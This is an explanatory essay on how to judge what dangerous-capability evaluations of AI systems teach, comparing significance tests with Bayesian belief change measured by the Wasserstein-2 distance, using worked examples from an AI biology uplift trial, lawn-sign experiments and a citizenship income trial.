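# Measuring what a dangerous-capability evaluation teaches: belief change, Wasserstein distance and significance tests

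## What a capability evaluation is for, and two ways to judge its result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a pathogen. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that one such test, a 2025 trial of AI help for beginners in a biology laboratory, showed no statistically significant effect on its main outcome. A member of the trial team, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, nonetheless called the result "very informative", in part because it had surprised most experts. Both judgements can be right, because a result that chance could have produced can still differ from what people believed beforehand.

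### What developers want to know

Large AI developers test for dangerous capabilities mainly because they have tied decisions to the results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the companies' published safety policies as if-then commitments, under which a company must take measures it specified in advance if a model's measured capability crosses a threshold. These measures range from restricting access to verified users to withholding the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that governments also base release decisions partly on such evaluations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

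Researchers disagree about how much a test can rule out. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) largely agrees, and adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is more hopeful, and argues that if a model does badly after a proper effort to draw out its abilities, confidence that it poses no corresponding risk should rise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also treats safety evaluations as informative, and says the useful question is which propositions they establish.

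The disagreement is partly about what "rule out" means. No finite set of tests can establish with certainty that a capability is absent, but a competent test with a reassuring result can make the capability less probable. The remaining task is to find out how much less probable.

### Benchmarks, red-team tests and uplift trials

Evaluators have three main methods, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names all three as examples, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to each model in the same form so that scores can be compared. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It is much less clear what such a score implies for a real laboratory. SecureBio regards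 most scores as lower bounds on capability, because a determined user with better tools, better prompts or further training of the model can often get more out of it than a standard test does. A score can also overstate capability if the answers leaked into the training data and the model memorised them.

In a red-team test, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for ways to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can adapt to the model they are testing. But the outcome depends on who the testers are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they play. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also object that red-team exercises usually end once harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could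 use that content or whether an ordinary web search would have served just as well.

An uplift trial addresses both gaps. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system and comparing the two groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI system alone, to distinguish real collaboration from a person merely passing on the model's output. The main reason to run an uplift trial, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the laboratory trial, is that benchmarks do not show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model during long, complicated work.

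Estimates of what benchmarks and uplift trials cost differ. SecureBio says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a large uplift trial costs millions. The METR post gives $1.9 million for the biology trial, against an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another, so the gap in starting costs may be smaller than people assume. Time is the harder constraint. Evaluators can run an existing benchmark on a new model for a fraction of what it cost to build, whereas a trial takes weeks of laboratory work, and developers launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was under way. Uplift results used to judge a current model therefore nearly always come from an older one.

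### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Each of these methods estimates an unknown quantity, conventionally written θ. For a benchmark, θ might be the share of a whole class of tasks that the model can solve. For a red-team test, it might be the probability that a given kind of attempt draws out harmful content. In an uplift trial, θ compares two success rates, using either their difference or their ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio has no finite value, and they propose treating that case as a warning that the model has made a new capability available.

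The prior is the probability distribution over θ before a result is in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ once the result is taken into account:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. The posterior after one study becomes the prior for the next.

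The arithmetic is simplest when the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the study is large enough for its estimate to have normally distributed error. Let the prior have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and let the study give an estimate y with standard error e, the standard deviation that the estimate would show over many repetitions of the study. The precision of a distribution is one divided by its variance. Precisions add, and the new mean is an average of the old mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision:

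1/s₁² = 1/s₀² + 1/e²

m₁ = (m₀/s₀² + y/e²) / (1/s₀² + 1/e²)

Suppose a security team expects an AI assistant to raise the share of planted software flaws that beginners find by 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6. A trial then gives an estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 3. The prior's precision is 1/36 and the estimate's is 1/9, so the estimate carries four times the weight. The posterior mean is (12 + 4 × 3)/5 = 4.8 points, and the posterior variance is 36/5 = 7.2, for a standard deviation of about 2.7. The team's probability that the uplift exceeds 10 points should therefore fall from 63% to about 3%.

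### P value, confidence interval and power

A conventional analysis of the same invented trial does not use the team's prior. It calculates a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. If the true uplift were zero and the standard error were 3, about 32% of trials would give an estimate at least 3 points from zero in either direction. The P value is therefore 0.32, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is not statistically significant. Because the calculation assumes there is no effect, 0.32 is not the probability that the assistant makes no difference.

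A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. Here it runs from roughly −2.9 to 8.9 points. Power is the probability that a study's result reaches significance if an effect of a stated size exists, so it depends on the size chosen. This trial had about 98% power for the 12-point uplift that the team expected, but only about 38% for a 5-point uplift.

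Researchers often plan studies for 80% power. For studies of harmful uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, at the 0.05 significance level, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

### Chance and belief as standards for the same result

We can ask whether chance alone could explain the invented trial's result and, separately, how much the result should change our beliefs. Chance alone could easily explain it, but it should still change beliefs a good deal, at least for a team that had expected 12 points.

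Some evaluators make the question about chance part of a formal decision rule. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon count uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as "material" only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. According to the paper, earlier assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgement, with no statistical threshold set in advance. Researchers can fix a rule like Amazon's before the data arrive, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the likely answer, so a developer cannot dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming a sceptical prior. But the rule gives the same label to every result that misses the cut-off, whether the trial excluded a large effect or was too small to exclude anything.

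Unlike a significance test, belief change gives credit for what a non-significant result rules out, but it depends on whose beliefs are measured. Suppose a second team had expected an uplift of 3 points from the start, with a standard deviation of 3. The same trial would leave its mean unchanged and narrow its standard deviation to about 2.1. The P value is 0.32 for both teams, yet the first has learned that it was badly wrong and the second that it was about right. How much a result teaches therefore depends on what its audience believed beforehand. An evaluator who wanted a study to look important could exploit this by choosing, after the fact, a prior that the result was bound to overturn.

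### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of scoring studies by belief change in this way comes from social science. In *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, Mikhaeil and Green (2025), a statistician and a political scientist at Columbia University, note that funders, journal editors and promotion committees constantly make informal judgments about how much was learned from a study. They propose writing down the research community's prior and posterior and reporting the Wasserstein-2 distance between them, which is roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They apply the measure first to four hypothetical studies, whose scores they call "only weakly related" to declarations of statistical significance, and then to four real field experiments on whether lawn signs win votes.

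They use the beliefs of the relevant community rather than those of the individual researcher. A result that a specialist foresaw may still astonish everyone else, so the field can learn a lot from it even if the specialist learns little. They suggest deriving the community's prior by formally pooling earlier studies, running a prediction market among experts, or using a survey that rewards honest answers. An accurate prior matters more here than in most Bayesian work, because two priors that lead to nearly the same posterior can imply very different amounts of learning.

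They define learning as any change in belief, whether or not the change is towards the truth, because nobody can measure the distance to a truth that nobody yet knows. By this definition, a field that moves from one view to another and then all the way back has learned twice. This matters for safety evaluators because a flawed evaluation that wrongly reassured everyone would score as well as a sound one that moved opinion equally far.

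A follow-up paper, *The Sequential Nature of Science* (Mikhaeil, Green and Blei, 2025), addresses part of that difficulty. It applies the measure to two sequences of studies, one from psychology and one on the minimum wage. The normal rule above treats every estimate as unbiased, so the posterior is always narrower than the prior, however surprising the result. The paper adds a bias term for each study, which covers both faulty methods and a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they care about, as when they experiment on rats to learn about people. A surprising study can then leave a field less certain, because it casts doubt on the earlier work. AI testing has a similar mismatch when student volunteers stand in for determined attackers.

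As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of the Mikhaeil and Green measure to an AI safety evaluation, though several works come close. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining expert priors with evaluation results into a posterior estimate of risk, but does not measure the distance between prior and posterior. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking AI risk over time, uses a Wasserstein distance to compare two risk estimates that start from different priors and draw on the same observations. The aim is to prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between the two estimates shrinks toward zero.

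The closest case concerns the biology trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked experts and practised forecasters to predict the trial's results and estimate the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak, then surveyed them again once they knew the results. They report how far the medians shifted and how many people revised up or down, but do not compute a distance between the distributions.

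## The Wasserstein-2 distance as a measure of learning

Turning a before-and-after survey of beliefs into a single number requires a rule for comparing two probability distributions. The Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) takes its rule from a problem about moving earth. In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a pit of equal volume but different shape with the least effort. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) reviews the many uses statisticians have since found for this idea, with probability in place of earth.

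### Moving probability from one shape to another

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI system's uplift is 0, 4, 8 or 12 percentage points, each with probability one quarter. After seeing a trial, the forecaster puts half the probability on 0 and half on 4. There are several ways to rearrange the first distribution into the second. One plan keeps everything in order: the quarter at 0 stays, the quarter at 4 moves to 0, and the quarters at 8 and 12 both move to 4. The distances are 0, 4, 4 and 8, the mean of their squares is 24, and the square root of that is 4.9 points. Another plan leaves the quarters at 0 and 4 alone and moves the quarter at 8 to 0 and the quarter at 12 to 4. The average distance is 4 points in both plans, but the second has two 8-point moves instead of one, so its root-mean-square distance is 5.7 points.

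W2 is the lowest root-mean-square distance that any plan can achieve, which here is 4.9 points. In general, let X follow the prior and Y the posterior. A plan is then a joint distribution of X and Y, which statisticians call a coupling, and

W2 = the minimum, over all couplings, of √E[(X − Y)²]

When θ is a single number, nobody has to search for the best plan, because it is always the one that keeps probability in order. The lowest hundredth of the prior goes to the lowest hundredth of the posterior, and so on up the scale. The quantile function Q(t) gives the value below which a share t of the probability lies, so Q(0.5) is the median. With Q₀ for the prior and Q₁ for the posterior,

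W2² = ∫₀¹ [Q₁(t) − Q₀(t)]² dt

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, Q(t) = m + s·z(t), where z(t) is the quantile of the standard normal curve. The gap between two normal quantile functions is therefore (m₁ − m₀) + (s₁ − s₀)·z(t). Over the whole range of t, z averages zero and its square averages one, so the cross term vanishes when we square the gap and average it:

W2 = √[(m₁ − m₀)² + (s₁ − s₀)²]

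Panaretos and Zemel point out that the formula holds whenever the prior and posterior belong to the same location-scale family, meaning that one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. Normal curves are only one such family.

In the invented trial of the previous section, one security team expected an uplift of 12 points. Its mean fell by 7.2 points and its standard deviation by 3.3, so its W2 is 7.9 points. The second team, which had expected 3 points, kept its mean and its standard deviation fell by 0.9, so its W2 is 0.9 points. By this measure, the first team learned about nine times as much as the second from the same trial, which had a P value of 0.32.

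If we plot each normal distribution as a point, with its mean on the horizontal axis and its standard deviation on the vertical, W2 is the straight-line distance between two points, given by Pythagoras's theorem. *Flatness of location-scale-shape models under the Wasserstein metric* (2025) shows that every location-scale family has zero curvature under this distance, which is why a flat plot can represent it exactly. All the posteriors at the same distance from a given prior form an arc around it, and they can be very different from one another.

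### Four results from one prior

Mikhaeil and Green illustrate this with four hypothetical studies that all start from the prior N(0, 10), where the first number is the mean and the second is the standard deviation. They give the posteriors, and the estimates and P values below follow from Bayes' rule.

| Posterior | Estimate (standard error) | P value | Change in mean, squared | Change in standard deviation, squared | W2 |
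|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(5, 5) | 6.67 (5.77) | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 |
| N(5, 2.5) | 5.33 (2.58) | 0.04 | 25 | 56.25 | 9.0 |
| N(3, 5) | 4.00 (5.77) | 0.49 | 9 | 25 | 5.8 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.00 (1.01) | 1.00 | 0 | 81 | 9.0 |

A table in their appendix gives the squared change in the mean for N(3, 5) as 49 and the squared distance as 74. The correct values are 9 and 34, though the distance of 5.8 that they report is right. They also describe N(5, 2.5) as insufficient to reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 0.05 level, but it is the only one of the four results that does reject it. This correction strengthens their argument, because the one significant result has the same distance, 9.0, as a result with an estimate of exactly zero, which is as far from significance as possible.

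A study can teach a lot even when it leaves the best guess unchanged. People who hold the prior N(0, 10) have little reason to trust their best guess, since they give a 16% chance to an effect above 10 and another 16% to one below −10. After the study that produces N(0, 1), both chances are practically zero. The probability at 20 has moved to 2, and the probability at −20 has moved to −2. These moves cancel out in the mean, but not in W2, because W2 squares them.

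Belief changes with equal scores can still lead to different conclusions. Someone who holds N(5, 2.5) is 98% sure that the effect is positive, while someone who holds N(0, 1) thinks it equally likely to be positive or negative. W2 has no sign, so it does not show whether a study raised or lowered concern. It therefore helps to report the signed change in the mean and the change in the standard deviation alongside the total, which researchers can do whenever the simple formula applies.

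### When a result increases uncertainty

Since the formula squares the change in standard deviation, a widening counts as much as a narrowing of the same size. Going from N(0, 5) to N(0, 10) scores 5, and so does the reverse. Mikhaeil and Green's example of a widening is the news that past research was fraudulent. Researchers become less certain about the effect, but they have learned that they were overconfident, and that can matter for what people do next. When the distribution widens from N(0, 5) to N(0, 10), the probability of an effect above 10 rises from about 2% to 16%. If the effect were uplift on a dangerous task, this sevenfold increase in the chance of a large effect would be important even though the best estimate had not changed.

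The bias terms that Mikhaeil and colleagues add to the normal rule allow for such a widening. In their random-effects model, study t gives an estimate

yₜ ~ N(θ + bₜ, σₜ²), with bₜ ~ N(0, τ²)

where σₜ is the standard error and bₜ is the study's bias. The important quantity is τ, the typical size of the biases, because the estimate of it rises when studies disagree by more than their standard errors can explain.

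Suppose a first study put an effect at 10 with a standard error of 1, and the field took it at face value and believed N(10, 1). A second study, just as precise, then finds 0. If we assume no bias, the posterior is N(5, 0.7), which means high confidence in a value that neither study supports. A common estimate of τ from two such results is 7, which gives a posterior of roughly N(5, 5). The distance from N(10, 1) is 5.0 to the first posterior and 6.4 to the second, which is farther because the field also loses confidence.

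The same paper extends the model by giving each research method its own bias, so a study with a more credible method can also change how people read older studies. Mikhaeil and colleagues apply the extended model to David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. Conventional pooling of all the studies gives that study little weight in hindsight, but the study-by-study distances suggest it was highly influential when it appeared. When many laboratories repeated one psychology experiment with the same method, the distances shrank as the replications accumulated.

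A study's W2 also depends partly on the order in which the studies are scored. Mikhaeil and Green score the four experiments on lawn signs, starting from the prior N(0, 5) for the change in a candidate's vote share in percentage points. The distances are 4.0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 5.4, although the direct distance from the first prior to the last posterior is only 4.6. The total is larger because the mean rose and then partly fell back. Only the third experiment reached significance by itself, with an estimate of 1.8 and a standard error of 0.9, but it scored a fifth as much as the first. Had it come first, it would have scored about 4.5. W2 is therefore a reasonable record of what a field learned at the time, but a poor guide to which study was best.

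### Why nearby beliefs lead to similar decisions

Many formulas would combine a change in mean with a change in spread. Mikhaeil and Green defend this one by appealing to decisions. Let L(a, θ) be the loss from taking action a when the true value is θ. We judge an action by its expected loss, and a study changes that judgement by

| E[L(a, θ)] under the prior − E[L(a, θ)] under the posterior |

This difference is small if the two distributions are close enough in W2, by a standard theorem that Mikhaeil and Green take from Cédric Villani's textbook on optimal transport. The theorem requires the loss to be continuous in θ and to grow no faster than θ². How close the distributions must be depends on the loss function and the starting beliefs. Mikhaeil and Green prefer a measure that works for a wide class of losses over one made for a particular choice, because a research community will use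 its knowledge in many decisions, most of which nobody has thought of yet.

For some losses we can also bound how much the judgement changes. If an extra point of uplift never changes the loss by more than K, moving probability by a distance d changes the loss by at most K × d. The average distance cannot exceed the root-mean-square distance, so the expected loss changes by at most K × W2. If each point of uplift added $2 million of expected harm, for instance, the security team's estimate of harm would have moved by $14.4 million, within the limit of $15.9 million.

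Squared-error loss gives a similar bound. Panaretos and Zemel list the triangle inequality among the properties of W2. Applying it to a distribution with all its probability on one value shows that the root-mean-square error a person expects from any fixed estimate cannot change by more than W2. The security team would have expected an estimate of 3 points to be off by 10.8 before the trial and would expect it to be off by 3.2 afterwards, a change of 7.6, which is close to the limit of 7.9. For an estimate of 12 points, the expected error only rises from 6.0 to 7.7.

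These guarantees do not cover a loss that jumps at a threshold. This is a serious gap for AI safety because developers' if-then commitments take effect at thresholds. Suppose a company must restrict a model if its uplift exceeds 10 points, and beliefs about the uplift move from N(9.9, 0.05) to N(10.1, 0.05). W2 is only 0.2 points, but the probability that the uplift exceeds the threshold rises from 2% to 98%.

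A large distance also does not imply that any decision should change, even though a small distance limits how much expected losses can change. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a choice between two actions, one of which is better if some event has a probability above 0.5. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 has considerable value because it changes which action is better. News that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 has no value to this decision-maker, who would have chosen the same action without it.

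They define the value of a piece of news as the gain, judged by the new beliefs, from choosing an action with the new beliefs rather than the old. For someone who must name a single number and whose loss is the squared error, this value is the squared change in the mean. The study leading to N(5, 2.5) therefore has a value of 25 and the one leading to N(0, 1) has a value of zero, although the two studies have practically the same W2.

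A better distance could not fix this. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric on beliefs equals the value of news in any decision problem. A measure can equal that value only if it is never negative, is zero when beliefs do not change, and gives the same total on average regardless of the order in which people read the news. Every metric meets the first two conditions, so metrics must fail the third. The proof assumes that the unknown can take only finitely many values, a minor restriction because we could round uplift to the nearest tenth of a point. Mikhaeil and Green do not claim that W2 measures the value of a study for a specific choice, and anyone who needs that value has to calculate it separately.

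*Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia, 2025) gives some independent support for using W2 to measure information. It proposes choosing experiments by the expected W2 distance between prior and posterior. It shows, again for an unknown with finitely many values, that if one experiment is always at least as informative as another, its expected distance is at least as large. Even when the expected distance has this property, a single experimental result can still mislead, for example if it is a fluke.

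### Units and the normalised distance

W2 has the same units as θ. The security team's distance is 7.9 percentage points, or 0.079 if it writes uplift as a fraction, and neither figure can be compared with a distance in dollars or years. Mikhaeil and Green suggest dividing W2 by the standard deviation of the prior, which gives the normalised W2. This equals 1 if a study removes all uncertainty and leaves the mean in place. The four hypothetical studies have normalised distances of 0.71, 0.90, 0.58 and 0.90. The value can exceed 1 if the mean moves far enough, as it did for the security team, whose normalised W2 is 1.32. The second team's is 0.29.

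Normalising also reduces the reward for pretending to know nothing. Suppose a first study moves a prior of N(0, 100) to N(0, 19), and a second then moves it to N(0, 3). The distances are 81 and 16 (Mikhaeil and Green print 9 and 4, the square roots), so the first study appears five times as instructive. But the first figure depends almost entirely on the choice of 100, which few people could defend as a real belief. The normalised distances are 0.81 and 0.84. The drawback is that a narrow prior inflates the normalised score. If overconfident forecasters turn out to be wrong, dividing by their small standard deviation makes the study look more instructive than it would for a less confident group that revised its mean by the same amount.

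Another criticism applies to quantities with a fixed range, such as a success rate. *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (Yang, Dong and Wu, 2026) shows that, under a uniform prior, W2 depends on where in the range the posterior lies as well as on how narrow it is. If the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the paper's formulas give a W2 of 29 points for becoming certain that the rate is 50%, and 37 points for remaining evenly split between 70% and 90%. Yang and colleagues call the higher score for the vaguer conclusion a "false reward".

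The objection is sound if we care only about how precisely people know the rate. But if we care about change in belief, the measure should count a move from an average expectation of 50% to one of 80%. Evaluators should still be aware of the effect, because reassuring results on dangerous tasks usually push beliefs towards the bottom of the range. From the same uniform prior, becoming certain that the rate is zero scores 58 points, twice as much as becoming certain that it is 50%.

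### Skewed beliefs and logarithmic scales

Beliefs about dangerous capabilities are often lopsided. An evaluator may think that uplift cannot be negative and is probably small, but has a slight chance of being very large. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points describes such a belief. Its median is 6.9 points, but it gives a 10% chance of an uplift above 23 points.

Suppose this evaluator sees the invented trial, with its estimate of 3 points and standard error of 3. Bayes' rule gives a posterior shaped like a normal curve with mean 2.1 and standard deviation 3, without the part below zero. Prior and posterior now differ in shape, so we need the quantile formula. These are some of the gaps that go into it, in percentage points:

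| Quantile | Prior | Posterior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| 99% | 46.1 | 9.4 | 36.7 |

W2, the root mean square of the gaps over all quantiles, is 10.3 points. About two-thirds of the squared distance comes from the top tenth of the distribution. This evaluator mostly learned that very large uplifts are improbable, which the change in the median barely reflects. Anyone computing W2 from a survey therefore has to ask about the extremes, because a question about the median alone would miss most of the movement.

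The simple formula would have been nearly right even here. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) splits the squared distance into three parts:

W2² = (m₁ − m₀)² + (s₁ − s₀)² + 2·s₀·s₁·(1 − ρ)

The first two parts are the ones in the simple formula. In the third, ρ is the correlation between the two quantile functions, which equals 1 when the distributions have the same shape. In the example, the parts are 44.4, 60.7 and 1.7, so the difference in shape adds less than 1% to W2 itself. But the simple formula still requires the true means and standard deviations, and a long tail affects both.

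One of Mikhaeil and Green's own examples shows how easy that is to overlook. They score a randomised trial in New York, which found that gaining citizenship raised incomes by 0.074 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.121. With a prior of N(0.3, 0.3), they obtain a W2 of 0.27. They then try what they call a more sceptical prior, a normal curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4 from which they remove all negative values, and obtain 0.34. But removing the negative values raises the mean to about 0.40, so this prior is more optimistic than the first, which is the main reason the disappointing result moved it further.

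Skew also depends on the scale. A forecaster might think about an annual risk in orders of magnitude, with beliefs about its base-10 logarithm that follow N(−2, 0.5), which gives a median of 1% and a 95% range from about 0.1% to 9.5%. If an evaluation halves the standard deviation to 0.25 without moving the centre, W2 is 0.25 and the normalised W2 is 0.50 on the logarithmic scale. For the same beliefs expressed as probabilities, W2 is 2.7 percentage points and the prior standard deviation is 3.2, so the normalised W2 is 0.83. Whether the centre moved also depends on the scale. The mean of the logarithm stayed at −2, but the mean probability fell from 1.9% to 1.2% because the evaluation made the highest risks much less likely.

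The choice of scale can reverse which of two studies has the larger W2. If one study lowers a firm estimate of risk from 10% to 5%, and another lowers a different firm estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the first study's W2 is about 50 times the second's when measured in probabilities, but the second's is more than six times the first's when measured in logarithms. Normalising by a standard deviation doesn't settle which scale is right, because it only removes the effect of changing units, such as from fractions to percentages.

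*A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) argues that this freedom is an advantage, because experimenters can choose a distance that reflects how they want to use the results. Someone who wants to estimate expected deaths should work with probabilities, because expected deaths are proportional to them. Logarithms of probabilities suit someone comparing safeguards that each cut a risk by some factor. An evaluator who chose between the two scales after seeing the results could make the same study look more or less instructive.

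## What a significance test answers, and why a null result can still be informative

A P value depends on how far an estimate lies from zero, while W2 depends on how far the estimate moves beliefs, so a study can look strong by one measure and weak by the other.

### Lawn signs and citizenship

In the four lawn-sign experiments that Mikhaeil and Green score, researchers randomly chose precincts where a campaign would put up a few dozen roadside signs, then compared the candidate's official vote share there with the share in precincts without signs. In the first experiment, the signs appeared to add 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The result was not significant (P = 0.14), yet it moved the prior N(0, 5) by 4.0 points. Hardly anyone had studied the question systematically before. People with that prior thought signs were as likely to hurt as to help, and after the experiment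 they should have been 92% sure that signs help.

The third experiment was the only significant one, with a P value of about 0.046, but it moved belief by just 0.8 points. The earlier experiments had already brought the expected effect to about 1.9 points, so the new estimate of 1.8 was almost exactly what people expected. The experiment raised the probability that signs help from about 90% to 99%.

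Ignoring the non-significant results would also weaken the final conclusion. If we pool all four experiments, weighting each by its precision, the estimate is 1.6 points and the P value is 0.03. If we drop the first experiment because it missed significance, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and the P value rises to 0.09.

The New York citizenship trial from the previous section is a clearer case of a null (non-significant) result that taught people a lot. A lottery gave some legal residents a voucher for the naturalisation fee, and researchers followed the incomes of 1,454 people for three years. The trial estimated the effect of citizenship on the incomes of the about 36% of participants who would become citizens with a voucher but not without one. The estimate was 0.074 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.121 and a P value of 0.54.

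Earlier studies mostly compared people who chose to apply for citizenship with people who did not. Some of the more credible ones found substantial income gains, but critics suspected that people with higher incomes were more likely to apply. The prior N(0.3, 0.3) reflects both these findings and the criticism. The trial moves it to N(0.11, 0.11), a W2 distance of 0.27, which is 90% of the prior's standard deviation.

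The probability that citizenship raises incomes at all hardly changed, from 84% to 83%, but the probability of a gain above 0.3 standard deviations fell from 50% to 4%. People learned about the size of the effect from the trial, and a test of whether the effect is exactly zero doesn't measure that.

### Precise and imprecise null results

A null result is much less informative if the study is imprecise. The second lawn-sign experiment estimated an effect of −1.4 points with a standard error of 5.7, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −12.6 to 9.8. Even if it had come first, it would have moved the prior N(0, 5) by only 1.4 points. That is a normalised W2 of 0.28, compared with 0.90 for the citizenship trial. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the citizenship trial made large effects much less credible.

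The useful comparison is between the study's standard error e and the prior's standard deviation s₀. Let r = e/s₀. Under the normal rule, the posterior standard deviation is s₀ × r/√(1 + r²), whatever the estimate turns out to be. So even if the estimate equals the prior mean exactly, the normalised W2 is

1 − r/√(1 + r²)

and any other estimate makes it larger. This minimum is 0.63 for the citizenship trial, where r is 0.40, and 0.25 for the second lawn-sign experiment, where r is 1.14.

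Researchers can calculate this before they collect any data. Mikhaeil and Green suggest choosing a study's size by how much people should expect to learn, instead of by its power to reach significance. If the prior is right about which estimates are likely, the root-mean-square value of W2 over all possible results is

s₀ × √[1/(1 + r²) + (1 − r/√(1 + r²))²]

This ranges from zero, for a study too noisy to be informative, to 1.41 × s₀, for a study with no noise. For the citizenship trial it is 0.34, so the trial's actual distance of 0.27 was a little below what people should have expected.

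An equivalence test can also identify precise null results, without a prior. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in either direction. The test then assumes that the effect is at least that large, rather than zero, and checks whether the data reject that assumption. At the 0.05 level, a study passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. For the citizenship trial, that interval runs from −0.13 to 0.27, so the trial passes with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations and fails with a margin of 0.2.

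In a safety evaluation, usually only the upper limit on the uplift matters. The invented trial in the first section estimated an uplift of 3 points, with a standard error of 3. It rejects an uplift of 10 points or more with a one-sided P value of 0.01, but for an uplift of 5 points or more the P value is 0.25. A developer could reasonably use this trial to argue against a large uplift, but not a moderate one.

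*The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-examines the estimates behind 135 claims of "no effect" in 81 articles from leading economics journals and finds that 36 to 63% of the estimates fail even lenient equivalence tests. Failing means that the data cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter, not that such an effect exists. The margin for these tests is hard to choose in AI safety because nobody has established how much uplift on a laboratory or planning task would be dangerous.

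### When "not significant" is the more informative result

People often hear only whether a result was significant. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics*, works out what they should conclude from that alone. Let R be the probability, judged by the prior, that the study will reach significance. Current beliefs must equal the average of the two sets of beliefs that people might hold afterwards:

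p(θ) = R × p(θ | significant) + (1 − R) × p(θ | not significant)

Rearranging this shows that the change in belief at every value of θ is R/(1 − R) times as large after a non-significant result as after a significant one. If people think a trial has an 80% chance of reaching significance, a non-significant result should change their beliefs four times as much as a significant one. A non-significant result is more informative whenever R exceeds one half. For the citizenship trial and the optimistic prior, R is about 62%, so the ratio is 1.7. For the second lawn-sign experiment, starting from N(0, 5), R is only 14%, so the ratio is about one sixth.

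Abadie uses the replications of 18 published studies to build a prior, and estimates from it that R is 56% for a typical laboratory experiment in economics. At that value, a non-significant result is about 29% more informative than a significant one. But the true R may be lower, because journals tend to publish studies that found large effects.

Abadie's measure of change counts how much probability moves but not how far, so the ratios do not carry over exactly to W2. The argument also applies only to people who know nothing except whether the result was significant. Anyone who has the estimate and its standard error learns nothing more from being told whether it was significant. Abadie recommends reporting confidence intervals.

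How much a significant result tells people also depends on their prior. With a smooth prior, the effect is almost certainly not exactly zero, so a very large study is almost certain to reach significance, and that result conveys practically nothing. But some hypotheses of no effect deserve substantial probability, such as the hypothesis that extrasensory perception does not exist. If people give more than about 53% probability to an effect of exactly zero, R stays below one half even in an enormous study, and significance is the more informative outcome.

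Imbens (2021) argues in *Statistical Significance, p-Values, and the Reporting of Uncertainty* that economists sometimes have good reason to test a hypothesis of no effect, but that they do so more often than is justified. AI evaluators may have good reason more often than economists, because a model that refuses every relevant question could plausibly give no uplift.

### Which results are worth publishing

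If belief change measures what a study contributes, journals might simply publish the results that change beliefs most. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, examine when that would be right. In their model, the public chooses an action using whatever a journal publishes, and otherwise takes a default action based on its existing beliefs. Publication has a cost c, such as the attention it takes away from other studies. If the public's loss is the squared error of its action, the journal should publish an estimate y when

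|y − m₀| ≥ (1 + e²/s₀²) × √c

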